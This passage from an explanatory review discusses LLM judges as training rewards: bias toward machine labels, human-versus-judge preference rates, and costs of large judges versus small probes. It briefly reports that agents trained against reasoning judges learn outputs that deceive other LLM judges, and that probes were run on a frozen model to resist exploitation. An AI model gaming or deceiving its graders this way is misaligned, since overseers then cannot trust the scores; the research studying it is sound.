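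The third objection is that the tests may favor machine labels. If one language model supplies the labels and a similar one scores the result, the agent may do well by matching preferences that only the models share. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that agents trained against judges that reason before answering can learn to produce outputs that also deceive other LLM judges. Banerjee and colleagues used judges from different companies, but told both to assess summaries by coverage, accuracy and coherence and to give little weight to tone. The human annotators may have used other criteria, so the machine labels had some advantage in the test.

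The best safeguard is to have people judge the finished agent, as Lee and colleagues did. Ren and colleagues did this too, and their human annotators preferred the new agent, as the LLM judges did, but at different rates. In the first set of conversations, two LLM judges preferred it in 80.2% and 84.9% of cases, and people preferred it in 75.3%. In the second set, the main judge preferred it in 62.0% and people in 70.3%.

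### The running cost of a judge

A judge that costs a cent per label becomes expensive when training needs millions of scores. Prasad and colleagues estimated the difference in cost for the task of reducing false claims in long factual answers by Gemma-3-12B, a Google model. When a detector flagged a doubtful claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it, and was rewarded for how well it did so.

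Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, graded a set of these attempts once. The researchers then fitted small classifiers, called probes, to predict the grades from Gemma's internal vectors, and used the probes' predictions as the main part of the reward. Calling Gemini throughout the first 300 training steps would have cost

$$32{,}768 \text{ attempts per step} \times 300 \text{ steps} \times \frac{\$35}{1{,}000} = \$344{,}064$$

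The actual computing cost of the rewards was \$3,818, for 12.43 hours on 128 processors at \$2.40 an hour each. The trained model made 10% fewer false claims on its own, and 58% fewer when the system also detected and corrected them as the model wrote. Gemini produced both the training grades and these measurements, though the researchers checked more than 500 examples of its grading by hand.

The \$344,064 is all web-search fees, and most judgements about conversation need no search. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues paid, one vote from Qwen-3-32B on a short conversation costs about 0.03 cents. The same 9.8 million judgements would cost about \$3,000 with one vote each, slightly less than the probes cost, and about \$98,000 with 32 votes each. A small fitted model therefore saves the most money when a good judgement needs a search, a large model or many votes.

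Estimates from other tasks also vary widely:

- *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) compares ways of finding errors in agents' work. A Claude Sonnet 5 judge cost \$10.70 to \$27.20 per 1,000 tasks, and a small trained scorer cost \$0.06 to \$0.73.
- For agents that operate computers, *OSReward* (2026) puts the cost of judging one test set at \$45 to \$100 with the most reliable judges. These were right on nearly 70% of the hard cases, while the best judge costing under \$3 was right on 57%.
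- *DecomposeRL* (2026) replaced a large judge with eight small trained ones in a system that checks factual claims. Training took 48 GPU-hours instead of 240, plus about 24 to train the small judges once, and accuracy fell by half a point.
- In the emotional-support experiments, training with the judge took 2.45 times as many GPU-hours as training the earlier system, whose rewards relied on cheaper measures such as word overlap.
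- *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found the cost manageable. Adding a judge lengthened training from 8.8 hours on four GPUs to 11.7 hours on five, which is about two-thirds more GPU-hours.

Prasad and colleagues ran their probes on a frozen copy of the original model to make them harder for the agent to exploit. They saw no sign of evasion in 360 training steps, but warn that longer training might produce it. They also suggest calling the expensive judge only when a probe's prediction is uncertain, a form of active learning.
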